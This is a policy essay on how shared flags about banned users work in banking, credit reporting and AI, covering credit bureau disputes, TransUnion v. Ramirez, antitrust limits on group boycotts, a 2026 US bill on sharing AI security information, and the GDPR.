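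- The bank has notified the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the programme.
- It has checked that the other institution is also registered.
- It shares the information for a permitted purpose, such as identifying possible money laundering.
- It has procedures to keep the information confidential.

Registration lasts a year, and a bank that forgets to renew it loses the protection, as Sattler (2026) points out.

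In June 2026, FinCEN issued new guidance to make banks more willing to share information under Section 314(b). Banks can now share based only on a suspicion of fraud, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* (2026). They don't have to identify laundered money or know that the suspect is the recipient's customer. They can share alerts in real time and personal details of any kind, but must not disclose a *suspicious activity report*, a confidential report that banks file with the government, or reveal that one exists.

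The guidance may not settle whether the legal protection covers fraud. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* notes that no court has tested the question, and some experts want Congress to say so in the statute. Despite the protection and official encouragement, only about 6,100 of the more than 324,000 institutions that file reports under US anti-money-laundering law, or about 2%, take part in the programme, though many of the others may be small businesses with little to share.

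This model avoids some of the problems of a list because a bank can explain the context, the recipient can ask questions, and the bank shares its suspicion only with institutions that have a use for it.

But the recipient is free to act on the information alone. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* explains that FinCEN's rules allow a bank to use it in deciding whether to open or keep an account. None of the four conditions concerns the accuracy of the suspicion, and the law also protects a bank that doesn't notify the person it has discussed. A Cifas marker at least has a filer, a category and an expiry date, and its subject can request a copy. Someone who loses an account after a private exchange between two banks may have no entry to find or dispute. Sharing without a list therefore limits how far a mistake spreads but makes it harder for the victim to discover.

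### Who pays for a mistake

A firm that files a wrong entry usually pays little compensation. Santander paid a man £250 in 2019 after filing a fraud marker against him over an application that turned out to be accurate, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Lloyds offered £100 in *DRN-5629077* after wrongly filing a different kind of fraud marker. The customer, who worked in financial services, said the error had cost him a job offer and accounts at other institutions. If a firm pays £100 to one in 20 of the people it wrongly marks, it pays an average of £5 per mistake. The ombudsman service also charges firms a fee for many of the complaints it handles, even when the marker was right.

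A firm that wrongly marks someone can owe less compensation if another firm has marked the same person. Cynergy Bank admitted that it had marked a man by mistake for two months in late 2024, but another firm's marker was on his record throughout. In *DRN-5574264*, the ombudsman awarded nothing because Cynergy's additional marker had probably made no difference. The other firm removed its marker in January 2025. If that marker was also wrong, each firm could have blamed the other for the harm.

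A match can also lead to a new marker. Santander filed one against a loan applicant because his details had appeared in fraudulent applications at other firms, according to its account in *DRN-5946650*. This may catch fraud, since fraudsters reuse stolen details. But if the real owner of those details applies for a loan, the bank adds another entry against them, partly because of the earlier ones.

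The recipient's incentives push in the same direction. Suppose an AI provider earns $50 from an honest customer and loses $1,000 to an abuser, and that it has received a flag on an applicant. If *p* is the probability that the flag is correct, refusing everyone with such a flag pays whenever

*p* × 1,000 > (1 − *p*) × 50

which is true for any *p* above about 5%. The provider would profit from refusing people even on the malware flags described earlier, of which only 8% were correct. If each wrongful refusal also costs the innocent person $500 and the provider had to cover that, refusing would pay only above about 35%. The figures are invented, but the gap between 5% and 35% arises because the person refused, and not the provider, bears most of the cost.

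By the same reasoning, providers have a financial incentive not to investigate flags. Suppose 90% of flags are correct and a review that always reaches the right answer costs $10 per person. For every 100 flagged applicants, the provider would spend $1,000 on reviews to keep ten honest customers worth $500 in total. Refusing all 100 is cheaper for the provider, although the ten honest applicants lose $5,000 in total. A provider that followed its incentives would therefore stop reviewing flags from a reliable source, even if it had promised to treat them as leads.

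Banks do have some reasons to file carefully. A bank that files carelessly may face a review by Cifas, and every member gains if the database is accurate. But with nearly 800 members, most of the harm from one member's mistakes falls on the other members and their customers. An exchange among half a dozen AI providers could do better, because recipients would soon notice if one member kept sending bad flags. They would notice only if they investigated the flags, however, and when a bad flag leads a rival to turn away a paying customer, the provider that sent it loses nothing.

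## Credit bureaux: disputes, corrections and what they miss

Firms that file a wrong fraud marker rarely face serious consequences. US credit reporting is a useful comparison because the law gives firms a stronger reason to be careful. It is the oldest large system for sharing unfavourable judgements about individuals, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970, imposes legal duties of accuracy on it.

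Lenders tell credit bureaux how their customers repay, and the bureaux sell reports to other lenders, employers and landlords. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion dominate the business. The old lender corresponds to the originator in an exchange between AI providers, and the new lender to the recipient, with the bureau carrying the signal between them. The Act may not cover such an exchange, but the people flagged in it would face the same risks.

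### The duties in the Fair Credit Reporting Act

The Act calls a company that supplies data a *furnisher*. The main duties follow an entry from the furnisher to the person it describes:

1. A furnisher must not report information that it knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is wrong. If it later finds a mistake, it must correct what it sent.
2. A bureau must follow reasonable procedures to assure the "maximum possible accuracy" of its reports.
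3. A lender or employer that turns someone down because of a report must tell them so. The notice must explain that they can get a free copy from the bureau and dispute mistakes, as the FTC told a Senate committee.
4. A bureau must show people what is in their file when they ask.
5. If someone disputes an entry, the bureau must carry out a free and reasonable reinvestigation, normally within 30 days, under the U.S. Code's *15 USC 1681i*. It must also pass the dispute to the furnisher, which has to investigate too.
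6. The bureau must correct or delete an entry that proves wrong or incomplete, and also one that it can't verify.
7. Most negative entries drop out of reports after seven years, although a bankruptcy can stay for ten.

The notice after a refusal matters most to people who don't know their file contains an error, because few people check it until something goes wrong. A lender that refuses an American because of a credit report tells them which bureau to ask, while someone with a Cifas marker may have to guess why a bank turned them down.

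Credit bureaux must delete disputed entries that nobody can verify, which favours the person in the file. If a lender ignores a dispute, the bureau has to remove the entry. An exchange of AI flags without such a rule could keep an accusation on record after the provider that made it had lost the evidence.

The Act is weaker against furnishers, the source of most errors. Only regulators can enforce a furnisher's duty not to supply wrong information. An individual can sue a furnisher only for mishandling a dispute that came through a bureau, so they have to find the error and complain to the bureau before they can have a claim.

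### How many reports contain errors

The best evidence comes from a study that Congress ordered and the FTC completed in 2012. According to Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports* (2013), 1,001 volunteers reviewed their reports from all three bureaux with a study associate. Those who found a possible error disputed it through the normal process. The FTC explained that FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit score, rescored the reports, and the researchers compared the originals with the reports issued after the disputes.

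| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found at least one possible error that might affect their score | 26% |
| Had at least one error that a bureau corrected after a dispute | About 20% |
| Had errors that could have led to worse terms for loans or insurance | 5% |

The FTC later expressed the last result as a share of the people who identified errors, about 20% of whom moved into a better risk tier, one of the bands that lenders use to set terms. These are the same people, since 20% of 26% is about 5%.

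The study counted an error as confirmed only if a bureau changed the report. This misses valid disputes that the bureaux rejected, and it wrongly includes accurate entries that they deleted because a lender didn't reply. The volunteers had expert help, so people checking alone would probably have found fewer mistakes.

A low error rate per entry can affect many people when the system holds many entries about each of them, so the result doesn't mean that a fifth of all entries were wrong. Suppose someone's three reports contain 45 entries, each with an independent 0.5% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.995⁴⁵, or about 20%.

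Most of those errors did little damage because a credit score combines many entries, including years of on-time payments. Four in five people who found an error stayed in the same tier. If an AI provider treats one flag as an automatic block, nothing else in the person's record can outweigh it.

In 2015, the FTC published a follow-up with 121 participants who had an unresolved dispute from the original study. Of these, 84 still believed that at least one disputed item was wrong, while the other 37 had come to accept the bureau's version. The 84 may also have been mistaken, but the follow-up suggests that a bureau's answer often doesn't convince the person who filed the dispute.

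### Why disputes fail

The clearest description of how a dispute works is the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. Equifax was handling about 765,000 disputes a month, and a typical one went like this:

1. The consumer wrote, phoned or used Equifax's website. The website offered ready-made descriptions of the problem, which covered less than a quarter of the codes that Equifax used internally.
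2. Equifax sent the furnisher an electronic form with one or two numeric codes for the type of dispute, sometimes a line of text, and any documents the consumer had attached.
3. The furnisher replied with a two-digit code, which meant that the entry was accurate or that Equifax should change or delete it.
4. Equifax's software applied the reply.

In the vast majority of cases, Equifax accepted the furnisher's answer without review, even if it held documents that contradicted the answer. The furnisher could not explain what it had checked, because the form had room only for the code.

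A furnisher that receives such a form decides whether the disputed information is wrong, and it can do so by comparing the form with its own account record. That will catch an error that arose between the two companies, such as a balance that the bureau recorded wrongly. It can't catch an error in the furnisher's own record, because the bureau's information came from that record.

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, saw her credit score fall by roughly 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband, according to ProPublica (2026). She disputed the debt twice with the bureaux and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaux replied that they had verified the debt as hers, without addressing the documents she had sent. In December 2025 she disputed the debt again by certified mail and enclosed a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that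 she wasn't responsible for it. TransUnion sent back a postcard saying it didn't believe the request had come from her. She sued all three bureaux in January 2026.

The security researcher could face the same problem in an exchange. If the second provider asks the first whether it banned the account for malware development, the accurate answer is yes. The researcher needs someone to reread the conversation, consider the employer's letter and judge whether the work really was malware development.

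Equifax often ignored letters of that kind. Its policy generally required a document to show the person's full account number, name and address, and sometimes the furnisher's letterhead. Staff rejected otherwise reliable papers that showed only part of the account number. Equifax didn't publish these requirements or tell people why it had rejected their documents, and its agents never looked at most of the documents people submitted online.

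The volume of disputes explains some of this. ProPublica found that in 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million entries. If each worked 250 eight-hour days, they would have had about 32 seconds per entry. Software must have settled most of the disputes. TransUnion says it has since hired more staff.

The bureaux argue that many disputes are illegitimate. Credit repair companies charge people to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones. Because a bureau must delete any entry the lender fails to verify, these companies have a reason to send disputes in bulk. A bureau also has good reason to consult the lender, which holds the contract and the payment history.

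When most disputes are invalid, careless reviewing looks accurate. If only 50 of every 1,000 disputes were valid, a reviewer who rejected all of them unread would be right 95% of the time but would wrongly reject everyone with a real error. Banned resellers who run thousands of AI accounts could also automate their appeals, and an innocent user's appeal would arrive in the same queue.

The CFPB also found that Equifax had no process for considering whether a furnisher was known to be unreliable. In a separate lawsuit, the CFPB's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses Experian of overlooking similar warning signs and of sending people confusing notices about the results. Experian has denied the allegations. Lenders are the bureaux' customers as well as their sources of data, while the people in the files can't switch to a competitor.

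### Deleted entries that come back

An error can return to a credit file after a consumer wins a dispute, because furnishers usually send bureaux updated data every month and may not have corrected the error in their own systems.

The Act requires bureaux to have reasonable procedures to keep deleted entries from reappearing. A bureau may not restore a deleted entry unless the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate. If it does, under the U.S. Code (2017) it must tell the person in writing within five business days, give the furnisher's name and address, and explain that the person can add a statement disputing the entry.

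These duties apply only if the bureau recognises the returning entry as one it has deleted, and Equifax had no effective way to do that. When a corrected error came back, Equifax treated the person's complaint as a new dispute and didn't tell the furnisher that the person had already won the earlier one. After two disputes about the same item within 90 days, its rules also presumed that any more were frivolous unless they contained new information. A person could therefore have a valid dispute presumed frivolous because Equifax kept repeating the same mistake.

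Deleted entries are even harder to recognise when another company reports them again. Lenders often sell unpaid debts to collectors, which then report the debts under their own names. In its lawsuit summary, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the CFPB alleges that Experian failed to match entries reported by new companies with ones it had already deleted, and so put them back on people's reports.

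An exchange between AI providers would have the same trouble with bans that other providers had copied from a flag the original provider later withdrew. Finding those bans would require each signal to include a record of the flag it came from, which is easy to add when a provider creates the signal and hard to reconstruct later.

Certification has limits, because the company whose record was wrong makes the statement. But it requires somebody at that company to vouch for the entry again, and it leaves a document that a court can examine.

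### Complaints and enforcement since 2025

Americans submitted about 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2025, or 88% of all complaints the CFPB received, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). About 5.1 million concerned the three big bureaux. In 2019, the CFPB received only about 352,400 complaints about all financial products combined.

The rise in complaints is a poor measure of how much accuracy has changed. One person can complain about up to four companies in a single session, and the CFPB blames much of the growth on credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI agents that submit complaints automatically. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 as suspected fraud, but one bureau returned more than 90% of them. Either that bureau received nearly all the fraudulent complaints or it suspected fraud much more readily than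 the others.

The government's response to the bureaux has changed sharply. The CFPB sued Experian and settled with Equifax in January 2025, days before President Trump took office. Equifax agreed to pay $15 million and reform its handling of disputes. The CFPB's findings went back to October 2017. If Equifax received 765,000 disputes a month from then until the settlement, the payment came to about 23 cents per dispute.

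The agency's new leadership then froze investigations and dropped several cases, including a lawsuit against TransUnion over alleged deceptive practices, which the company denied. According to ProPublica, in July 2024 the CFPB had also approved a case about TransUnion's handling of disputes, but never brought it. The Experian lawsuit continues. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected the CFPB to start no enforcement cases in 2026 except those about furnishers' duties.

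Experian and TransUnion resolved a smaller share of complaints in consumers' favour as enforcement declined. Experian's share fell from nearly 20% in 2024 to less than 1% in 2025, and TransUnion's roughly halved between the summer and October of 2025. Equifax, which remained under a legally binding order, showed no similar decline.

This pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that supervision makes bureaux correct more errors. TransUnion said it had begun sending poorly documented complaints from third parties to an internal channel. The CFPB found that the bureaux had defined "closed with relief" differently. It reported that they closed 2.1 million complaints with relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. The total rose even as Experian's share fell sharply, so a consumer's chance of a correction depended heavily on which bureau held the error.

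In 2026, the CFPB also made it harder to bypass the bureaux through its complaint system, by telling people to dispute an error with the bureau before complaining to the agency. The agency argues that the Act sets up this order and that mass complaints delay help for people with real problems. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, replied that nothing in the law that created the CFPB requires people to contact a bureau first.

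The rule is also hard to apply because consumers and bureaux disagree about whether the consumer has already disputed an error. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), which covers January 2024 to June 2025, around 90% of complainants said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian usually confirmed it at least as often as consumers claimed it. Any mistakes by consumers wouldn't easily explain why the bureaux' answers differ so much.

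The CFPB said in August that it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints because it considers them one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). It has also proposed cutting its consumer response team to 40% below its size at the start of 2025 (WTOP, 2026, *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB*).

Private lawsuits can fill part of the gap. In August 2026, Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to people whose credit scores it had misreported to lenders because of a three-week coding error in 2022, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. That is almost seven times the CFPB's penalty. But to sue for damages, people must show an injury that a court will recognise, and a Supreme Court decision has made that impossible for many people with errors in their files.

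### TransUnion v. Ramirez

When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in 2011, the dealer checked his credit. TransUnion's report carried an alert that his name matched one in the "OFAC database". OFAC is the Treasury office that keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals with whom Americans generally may not do business. The salesman refused to sell him the car, according to JD Supra.

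Ramirez was not on the list. Cruz-Alvarez (2021) notes that TransUnion's software compared only first and last names, and many law-abiding people share a name with someone on the list. Credit files usually contain a date of birth, and comparing it would have ruled out many of the false matches.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files had carried such an alert during a seven-month period. They argued that TransUnion had not followed reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, or about $7,300 each, and an appeals court reduced the total to around $40 million, according to National Review.

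In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of the class could not sue for damages in federal court. The Constitution requires plaintiffs there to have suffered a concrete harm, even if a company has broken a federal law meant to protect them. The majority asked whether the harm closely resembled one that American courts had traditionally recognised, and compared the alerts to defamation.

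A false statement defames someone only if another person receives it. TransUnion had sent outside businesses reports containing the alert about 1,853 class members, including Ramirez. The majority held that these people had suffered a concrete harm to their reputation. They did not each have to prove that a lender had turned them down. The alerts on the other 6,332 members had stayed in TransUnion's files during the period, so those members could not claim damages over the company's procedures.

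The 6,332 class members whose alerts had not been sent argued that the alerts put them at risk. TransUnion had sent out 23% of the class's alerts in seven months. If it had sent the same share of the remaining alerts every seven months and nobody had corrected the files, only about 11% would have been unsent after five years (0.774^8.6). The rate would probably have slowed, since people who often apply for credit would have been among the first affected. The majority held that a risk of future harm could justify a court order to prevent it but was not enough for damages.

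Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan. According to the Federalist Society, Thomas argued that violating a person's private legal right had historically been enough to let them sue. On that view, TransUnion had violated the right of each of the 8,185 people to reasonable care over their own file.

The class had also complained about the letters that TransUnion sent to people who asked for their files. The company had left the alert out of the main report and described it in a separate mailing, without the required summary of their rights. The court allowed only Ramirez to sue over this, because nobody else had shown that the format had harmed them. Yet Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) explains that the disclosure rules exist so that people can find and correct errors before a bureau sends them to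 anyone. People who could still have prevented the harm therefore could not claim damages for a confusing warning.

While a mistaken flag stayed in the originator's own records, the AI user would be in a similar position to the 6,332 class members in TransUnion v. Ramirez whose misleading credit files were not sent to third parties. Once the originator sent another provider a signal naming the user, the user would be closer to the 1,853 whose reports were sent out, even if no provider had yet refused them an account.

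The design of an exchange would then affect who could sue. If it sent every flag to every member, each mistake would reach outsiders immediately. If it disclosed a flag only when a member asked about an applicant, most mistakes would never leave the provider that made them, which is better for the people wrongly flagged. But a wrongly flagged person would have no claim for damages until they applied to another member, when the flag might already be leading to their rejection. Until then, the provider that flagged them would have little financial reason to check the flag.

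## What the law permits and requires

AI providers would have to satisfy antitrust law to set up an exchange for flagged-user signals, because they compete for the customers they would be warning each other about. Consumer-reporting law would matter only once the exchange existed.

### Why refusing the same customer can be a boycott

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A *group boycott* is an agreement between competitors not to deal with a particular person or company. Courts condemn the most harmful boycotts without further inquiry, as they do price-fixing, and judge the rest under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

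A boycott can be unlawful even when it serves a good cause. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), clothing makers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held the agreement unlawful and said the result would have been the same even if copying had been illegal in every state. Distillation is also a kind of copying, and distillers often run competing models. Providers that agreed to refuse a suspected distiller would therefore resemble the guild more than providers that agreed to refuse a romance scammer, who isn't a competitor.

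Exchanging information is legally much safer than agreeing on how to act on it. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers told one another about customers who paid late and about contractors who were using special contracts to get more cheap cement than they were entitled to. The Supreme Court found nothing unlawful in this because the government hadn't shown any agreement about how the companies would use the information or which customers they would give credit.

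Two AI providers that share a flag and then decide separately what to do are in much the same position as the cement makers in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), who lawfully shared information about contractors to prevent fraud. An exchange whose rules made every member refuse anyone another member had flagged would look more like the guild in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), whose members unlawfully boycotted retailers that sold copied designs. Treating a signal as a lead to investigate is therefore safer for the companies and fairer to the user. It isn't a complete defence, because a court can infer an agreement from how companies behave.

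How an exchange treats the people it excludes can also matter legally. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange made its members cut their private wires to a Texas securities dealer and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court ruled against it in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), largely because the dealer had been given no explanation and no chance to respond. The Court limited that ruling in 1985, when it held that the lack of a hearing did not by itself make it illegal for a buying cooperative to expel a member.

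The security researcher in the earlier example would probably struggle to win a boycott case. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff has to show harm to competition, and excluding one customer barely affects competition. Antitrust law therefore mostly restrains the companies and does little to help a person they flag by mistake.

### Why providers are cautious

In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, as Just Security recounts. They have issued no equivalent statement for AI, and in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to Cadwalader's *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* (2026).

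Antitrust enforcers are still watching exchanges of information between competitors. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes the Justice Department intervening in lawsuits about a benchmarking service. State attorneys general are also making these exchanges a priority, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

In testimony quoted by Just Security, Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, said its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it at all. In his milder written version, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), submitted for a House hearing on 4 June, he asked for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation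 would be especially valuable.

This seems to conflict with the April report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation, but both can be true if the companies were sharing only a little. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, notes that the companies were reportedly still unsure what they could lawfully share.

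AI providers already face an antitrust lawsuit over alleged coordination. In a complaint filed on 18 September 2026, four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow the development of AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs treat that as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They are seeking triple damages. The case concerns the pace of development, and nobody has alleged a boycott of users, but an exchange that published a rule requiring its members to refuse flagged people would give a plaintiff similar evidence.

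### The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a bill to remove this uncertainty. The Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", or agree to delay or limit the release or use of AI to reduce such a risk.

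The text defines six covered risks. In simplified form, they are the potential for AI to:

- be stolen, distilled, weaponised or deployed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity one of them controls, in a way that significantly threatens national security
- substantially help someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure with a significant effect on security or public health
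- escape the control of the people or authorities responsible for it
- improve itself, or help other AI to improve itself, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill's list of dangers omits most of the reasons providers ban individuals, including ordinary fraud, harassment, romance scams, breaches of regional limits and planning a school shooting. The bill would not protect a signal about a small-time scammer, or one about an American start-up that distils a rival's model, unless the distillation created one of the listed dangers.

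The bill could easily cover the hypothetical researcher's case, though. It requires companies to share in good faith but doesn't require their flags to be accurate. The company that raised the flag believed the conversation was about malware, and the bill doesn't define "offensive cyber weapon".

The sharing must also be for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the covered risk, which the bill defines to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of the action serves other ends. A provider that sent its competitors one list of everyone it had banned, mostly for bulk sign-ups and fraud, would probably fail that test. It would need a separate channel for the serious cases.

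The protection is an *affirmative defence*, which means that a company accused of breaking antitrust law has to raise it and prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. A company with thin records of why it shared a particular flag could lose the protection, so the bill gives providers some reason to document their decisions.

Recipients must use the information for a covered security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. A recipient couldn't pass a list of flagged accounts to its sales staff, for example. However, the bill doesn't require anyone to check whether the information is true.

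The clause on boycotts is harder to interpret. It excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising and boycotting from the permission to share information. On a natural reading, providers could tell one another about a user but couldn't agree to all refuse the user. But the clause limits only the part of the bill about sharing. The other part lets companies agree to limit the "use" of AI if they first send the Justice Department a written notice, which the department must keep from the public. A company might argue that refusing a class of dangerous users is such a limit. The sponsors evidently didn't intend that, since *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary from Schiff's office, lists boycotts among the things that stay illegal.

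The Attorney General could seek an injunction if the companies failed to prove their defence, or if their cooperation was likely to increase AI security risks overall. The text gives wrongly flagged users no comparable remedy. It does not require companies to remove personal data before sharing, to tell people that a company has named them, or to correct mistakes.

### The older cybersecurity law

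The sponsors present their bill as an extension of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share technical signs of cyberattacks with each other and the government. Schiff's office says the bill "tracks" the older law (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026), but the two texts differ in ways that matter for individuals.

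| | 2015 law | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Signs of cybersecurity threats, and defences against them | Six AI security risks |
| Personal data | The sender must remove what it knows to be personal information not directly related to the threat | No duty |
| Breaches of consumer terms of service | Not a cybersecurity threat if nothing else is wrong | Not mentioned |
| Customer lists | The law doesn't permit exchanging them | Not mentioned |
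| Lawsuits it blocks | Antitrust claims and other claims over the sharing | Antitrust claims only |

The duty to remove personal data protects bystanders better than it protects suspects. A company that shares the network address behind an attack must remove the names of unrelated customers who appear in the same log. But it may keep information that identifies the suspected attacker, because that is directly related to the threat, so the shared data can still identify someone who was wrongly suspected.

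The exclusion for terms of service would protect chatbot users more. A user who has only broken a provider's consumer terms of service doesn't count as a cybersecurity threat under the 2015 law, so the law doesn't cover a signal about them. The new bill has no such exclusion. It also removes customer lists from the 2015 law's list of exchanges that it does not permit, even though a list of flagged accounts is a kind of customer list.

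The older law protects companies more broadly than the 2026 bill. It authorises sharing even where other laws would prohibit it, and it requires courts to dismiss suits over sharing that followed its rules, whatever the legal basis of the claim. The bill covers only antitrust, so an AI provider that relied on it could still face claims under privacy or defamation law.

The original term of the 2015 law ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it through temporary funding measures. It is now in force until 11 December 2026, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035 through the annual defence bill, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Senator Rand Paul,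 who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

It isn't clear how far the law covers threats to AI. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share cyber threat information, told Roll Call that the law's definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but that it should mention distillation explicitly. Just Security argues that the law doesn't cover the new risks.

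### The bill's prospects and the argument over it

The bill has not become law. PolicySoup, a site that tracks legislation, lists the Senate and House versions as referred to the judiciary committees (*S. 5105*, 2026; *H.R. 9914*, 2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill.

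A Just Security article, whose authors helped draft the bill, makes the fullest case for it. They argue that new agency guidance would not be enough because it can't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Getting agency approval through existing procedures often takes months, while a threat may need a response in days. Small companies are worse off because they aren't in the Forum and can't spare lawyers to study each exchange. The 2014 statement on cybersecurity didn't reassure companies either, and Congress passed a law the next year.

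For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether safety cooperation between AI companies needs an exemption from antitrust law. Almost none wanted Congress to write one, but many wanted guidance or quick replies to requests for approval. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

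Others doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration has called it "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep rivals out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

These objections are mainly to agreements to slow development and are much weaker against sharing information. Congress could pass the first half of the bill without the second. But the first half would still make companies less hesitant to name people to each other without giving those people any protection, a weakness neither side has discussed much. The 2015 law shows that Congress can attach a privacy duty to an exemption.

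### European data protection law

The main protection for people in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about an identifiable person. A hashed email address is still personal data for a recipient that can match it to a customer.

A company needs a legal basis to send or use such data. The most likely one for an exchange is *legitimate interest*, which requires that the company or a third party has a lawful interest, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the person's own interests and rights don't outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show. If a description of a jailbreak would protect the recipient just as well, the originator can't justify sending a name. In the balancing step, a reseller with hundreds of fake accounts has a weak claim to privacy, while the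 researcher has a stronger one and wouldn't expect a question to one chatbot to reach another company.

Article 10 of the GDPR adds a further limit for data about criminal convictions and offences, which companies may process only under official control or where a law with suitable safeguards permits it. European countries differ on how this applies to suspicions. Dutch law requires companies to get a licence from the privacy regulator before sharing a blacklist that contains such data. UK law, which kept the GDPR after Brexit, expressly includes allegations but lets members of an anti-fraud organisation such as Cifas share them to prevent fraud. AI providers have no obvious equivalent for sharing allegations about malware or weapons.

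The reason code that helps a recipient judge a flag could also make the signal unlawful to send. "Banned for malware development" may well amount to an accusation of a crime, while "banned for breaking regional limits" does not.

The GDPR also gives people several ways to find and fix a mistake:

- A recipient that gets someone's data from another company must normally tell the person within a month, and say where it came from. It can withhold the notice if telling the person would seriously impair the purpose, and providers would probably rely on that for suspected abusers.
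- Anyone can ask a company what data it holds about them and who has received it. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company must normally name the actual recipients if the person asks.
- People can have wrong data corrected, and can have data erased when the company no longer needs it or never had a lawful reason to hold it. While a company checks a disputed entry, the person can ask it to stop using the data.
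- A company that corrects or erases data must tell every recipient, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

The last duty would help stop a mistaken flag from persisting at other providers, but it covers only the data, not what a recipient did because of it. If provider A withdraws its flag on the researcher, it must tell provider B. The rule does not require B to reopen the account, though B would struggle to justify keeping a ban based on a withdrawn flag.

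### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. Unless a law authorises the decision and sets its own safeguards, the person can contest the outcome, explain their side and ask for a human to intervene.

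The Court of Justice widened this rule on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, it gave her only general information, arguing that the details were a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had decided to refuse the loan.

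The court disagreed. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, people could be left without an explanation, because the bank made the final choice but couldn't explain the score, and the bureau, which could, had no duty to.

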